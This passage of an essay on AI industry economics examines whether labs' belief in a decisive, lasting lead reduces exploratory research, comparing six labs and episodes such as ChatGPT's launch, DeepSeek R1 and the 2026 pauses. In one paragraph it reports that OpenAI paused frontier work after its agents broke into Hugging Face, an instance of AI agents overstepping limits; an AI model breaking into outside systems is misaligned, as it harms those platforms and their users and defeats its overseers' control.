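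Product competition also puts a different kind of pressure on slow research. A firm that loses customers this year can win them back with next year's product, so a project that finishes after a rival's may still make money, whereas it would earn nothing in a race for a final prize. Price competition lowers what firms earn now, while belief in decisive advantage raises what they expect the winner to earn later. A price war between AI labs could therefore leave less money for research without changing the prize gap, and labs with comfortable profits could still race hard.

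Patent counts are a poor measure of exploration because firms patent refinements as well as new ideas. The British scale also suits a lab like OpenAI poorly. OpenAI's losses would count as a sign of extreme competition, but more than half of its costs in 2025 were for research, much of it meant to produce future models.

In some product markets, one company does come close to a lasting win. Griffith and Van Reenen describe how each search on Google helps improve its search engine, which attracts more users and more searches, so that even Microsoft, with all its money, has struggled to make a rival as attractive. The commercial version of the belief about AI is almost exactly the same, and in search it came true. But no lab has so far gained as durable a lead with language models, and customers have moved between labs within months.

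### The decline of corporate laboratories

AT&T's Bell Labs is the usual example of corporate research done with no product in mind. Its researchers invented the transistor and information theory in the late 1940s, when AT&T held a government-protected monopoly on most American telephone service. AT&T had in effect already beaten its competitors, so it could wait ten years for a discovery and still control the telephone network.

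Large companies have since withdrawn from much of this work. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem and the challenge of translating science* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) reports that patents now make less use of novel science, a drop correlated with large firms publishing less, especially in the physical sciences. The withdrawal began decades before anyone expected AI to give a company an unbeatable lead, so companies can abandon exploratory research without that belief.

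But Bell Labs doesn't show that monopoly is best for innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen cite Watzinger and colleagues, who found that innovation increased substantially after the American government broke up AT&T. They also cite Kang, who found more innovation while prosecuted American cartels operated than after the authorities suppressed them. Kang attributes this to easier financing rather than weaker competition. Perhaps protected profits pay for some unusually long projects while the lack of competition holds back many ordinary ones. Total innovation could then rise after a break-up even as long-term research shrinks.

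AT&T's position is relevant to AI labs because it was secure. A lab that believed it had already gained a decisive advantage would feel just as secure. So belief in decisive advantage, which discourages exploratory research while a lab is still competing, could allow it once the lab thinks it has won.

### Comparing six labs

If belief in decisive advantage reduces exploratory research, labs that hold it more strongly should have narrower research portfolios. There is little evidence on how strongly each lab holds the belief or how broad its portfolio is.

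| Lab | Evidence about belief | Known research portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closest to stating the belief, in its 2023 pitch deck | Large interpretability programme; little public information about new architectures |
| OpenAI | Feared a late race in 2018; expected a smaller lead in 2025 | Developed reasoning models; refused Tworek's requests and underfunded Superalignment |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis has put Chinese models perhaps months behind | About half its effort on "innovation", including text diffusion |
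| Microsoft AI | Microsoft's chief executive is content for others to lead | Scaling; the exploratory group it absorbed has lost its founding leaders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that releasing one model gives up no great advantage | Heavy spending on its main models; job cuts at FAIR |
| Safe Superintelligence | No clear statement about lasting leads, but a plan to go straight to superintelligence | A search for a method unlike today's language models |

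If exploration means research on new architectures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fit the claim that belief in decisive advantage reduces funding for exploration. Anthropic comes closer to stating the belief, and DeepMind has shown more public interest in alternative architectures. But Google's search business could explain the difference just as well, because it gives DeepMind money that Anthropic has to raise from investors or earn from its models. The comparison also relies on what the labs disclose, and a secretive lab may be exploring more than it reveals.

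Anthropic and Microsoft AI contradict the claim that belief in decisive advantage leads labs to fund less exploratory research. Microsoft seems relaxed about who leads, yet its AI division shows little interest in research, while Anthropic pays for a large programme of slow interpretability work. Meta's position in 2024 contrasts with Anthropic's in a similar way, although Zuckerberg's more recent writing stresses racing more. Anthropic's founders also care about safety for its own sake, which could outweigh any effect their belief about winning has on the budget.

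Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have very different research portfolios, even though neither lab's parent company needs outside investors to survive and neither lab's leaders have clearly said they believe in decisive advantage. This counts against belief as the main explanation for the difference, and against a simple version of the revenue explanation. Differences in scientific judgment, or in how much each company values predictable results, fit the evidence better.

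Safe Superintelligence explores even though its prize gap looks large. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, reports that Sutskever thinks scaling is giving diminishing returns and that language models generalise too poorly, doing superbly on particular tasks but failing when the setting changes. He planned to release no intermediate products, so the company has staked nearly everything on a distant prize. It resembles the racer in the two-project model who thinks only the slow project can win.

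The company also has no customers to satisfy. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), it had no revenue in July 2026, no plans to sell AI products soon and only 33 people listed on its LinkedIn page. This fits the revenue explanation. The situation may be changing, though, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a month later that a first product could be near.

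Comparing six labs would prove little even with perfect information. Six labs form 15 pairs, and if belief and exploration were unrelated, random rankings would still make at least 12 of those pairs fit the claim about 7 percent of the time. At least 13 would have to fit for the result to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. But nobody can rank the labs with confidence on either measure, several pairs plainly don't fit, and the labs aren't independent, since former OpenAI researchers founded two of the other five.

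### When beliefs or pressure changed

Following the same labs over time avoids some of these problems, because founders and culture vary less within a lab from year to year than they do between labs. Four episodes changed what labs believed or how hard they had to compete.

ChatGPT's success after November 2022 increased both the pressure for revenue and the apparent value of being first, so the labs' response to it can't separate the effects of the two. New Savanna's *The Shock and the Narrowing* (2026), an essay that Claude wrote at a blogger's request, argues that a varied field turned to language models within about eighteen months. It attributes the shift to reasonable choices by companies, investors and students, none of whom needed to expect a permanent winner. But the essay gives no data on research budgets, and the response was less uniform than it suggests. Google merged its two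 AI labs within five months. At Microsoft, however, Langford and his colleagues set up their exploratory group in response to ChatGPT, and OpenAI went on to develop reasoning models. The sudden increase in competition seems to have created some exploratory work as well as ending some.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is a better test of belief's effect, because it gave every lab new evidence that rivals could catch up. Altman said that OpenAI's lead would be smaller. If belief in a lasting lead had been holding exploration down, exploration should have taken a larger share of research afterwards. Nothing public shows that it did. OpenAI's research spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but its accounts don't separate exploration from scaling. Meta didn't scale back its plan, announced that month, to spend $60–65 billion on capital projects in 2025, and nine months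 later it cut jobs at FAIR, its fundamental research lab.

These facts are modest evidence against the belief being the main cause. They don't isolate the belief's effect, because R1 also brought a rival closer. In the race models, a close rival creates urgency, which could have cancelled any benefit to exploratory research from doubting that leads last. R1 also made reasoning training look cheap and effective, so a lab could have moved money into refining that method for purely scientific reasons.

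In December 2025, with Google's Gemini gaining ground, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He put off work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. These were products, so postponing them doesn't show that OpenAI cut exploration. Tworek left the following month, but OpenAI had turned him down repeatedly, and the disagreement may well have started before the code red. OpenAI responded to a threat to its user base by working on the product its customers already used, as the revenue explanation predicts. A company that didn't believe in decisive advantage would probably have done the same.

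The pauses of 2026 also offer evidence of how much urgency the labs felt. In August, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, Axios reported. Leaders who thought that every week could decide a permanent victory would have a strong reason not to pause. OpenAI may have judged that a few weeks mattered little, or that losing control of its models would be worse than losing the lead.

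Siegler lists less flattering explanations for the pause. The labs may have wanted to shut out newcomers or slow their own spending before going public, or they may have run out of compute. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside. The pause can't have held back everything, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI hasn't published what it did with any chips the pause freed. Anthropic's 6 percent figure for safety work covers a single week in July, before OpenAI's pause, so it can't show whether safety's share of compute changed at either company.

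The public figures for the four episodes don't show any research budget changing as expected if belief in decisive advantage were influencing it. Such a change could still have happened, because spending on exploratory research could double or halve within those totals without outsiders noticing.

### When the strategy comes first

A lab already committed to scale has good reason to profess belief in decisive advantage, because doing so helps it raise money for chips. Several of Anthropic's founders committed to scale before the company made its clearest known statement of this belief. They had worked on scaling at OpenAI before they started Anthropic in 2021, and the statement came in a 2023 pitch deck, where Anthropic warned investors of an unbeatable lead. The founders may have held the belief privately all along.

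Existing data centres strengthen this incentive. New Savanna's essay argues that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware suited mainly to current methods, so they have an interest in language models succeeding whether or not they are the right approach. The argument is probably too strong for chips, since many new architectures would run on the same ones. It applies better to methods that need different hardware.

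Disbelief in decisive advantage can also suit a company's interests. Siegler points out that it's easier to say you don't care about the frontier when you aren't there. Microsoft and Amazon want to direct customers to whichever model suits a job at a good price, and that business looks best if no single model wins. Sutskever's view that scaling is fading suits his company, which started with far fewer chips than OpenAI. He helped build OpenAI's early models, so his view of the science deserves consideration, but it is no more disinterested than Anthropic's.

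Belief in decisive advantage and low funding for exploratory research may also have a common cause. A lab leader who is confident that larger models will keep improving has a scientific reason to build them, and also has reason to expect the company with the most chips to extend its lead. That leader would fund little exploration and believe in decisive advantage, but giving up the belief would barely change the budget. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a case in which something outside the science changed how long leads last. Much better protection against theft and distillation would be one example, if it made a lab's leaders expect longer leads without changing their views on scaling.

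Safe Superintelligence may soon provide a smaller test. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that the money will let the company increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. If labs try few ideas because tests are expensive, the company should now try more. But Sutskever has said that it has research worth scaling and needs a large computer to do it. If most of the new chips go to one method, the company will have moved from exploring to scaling, as OpenAI did with transformers and again with reasoning, despite having no customers and little earlier investment in scale.
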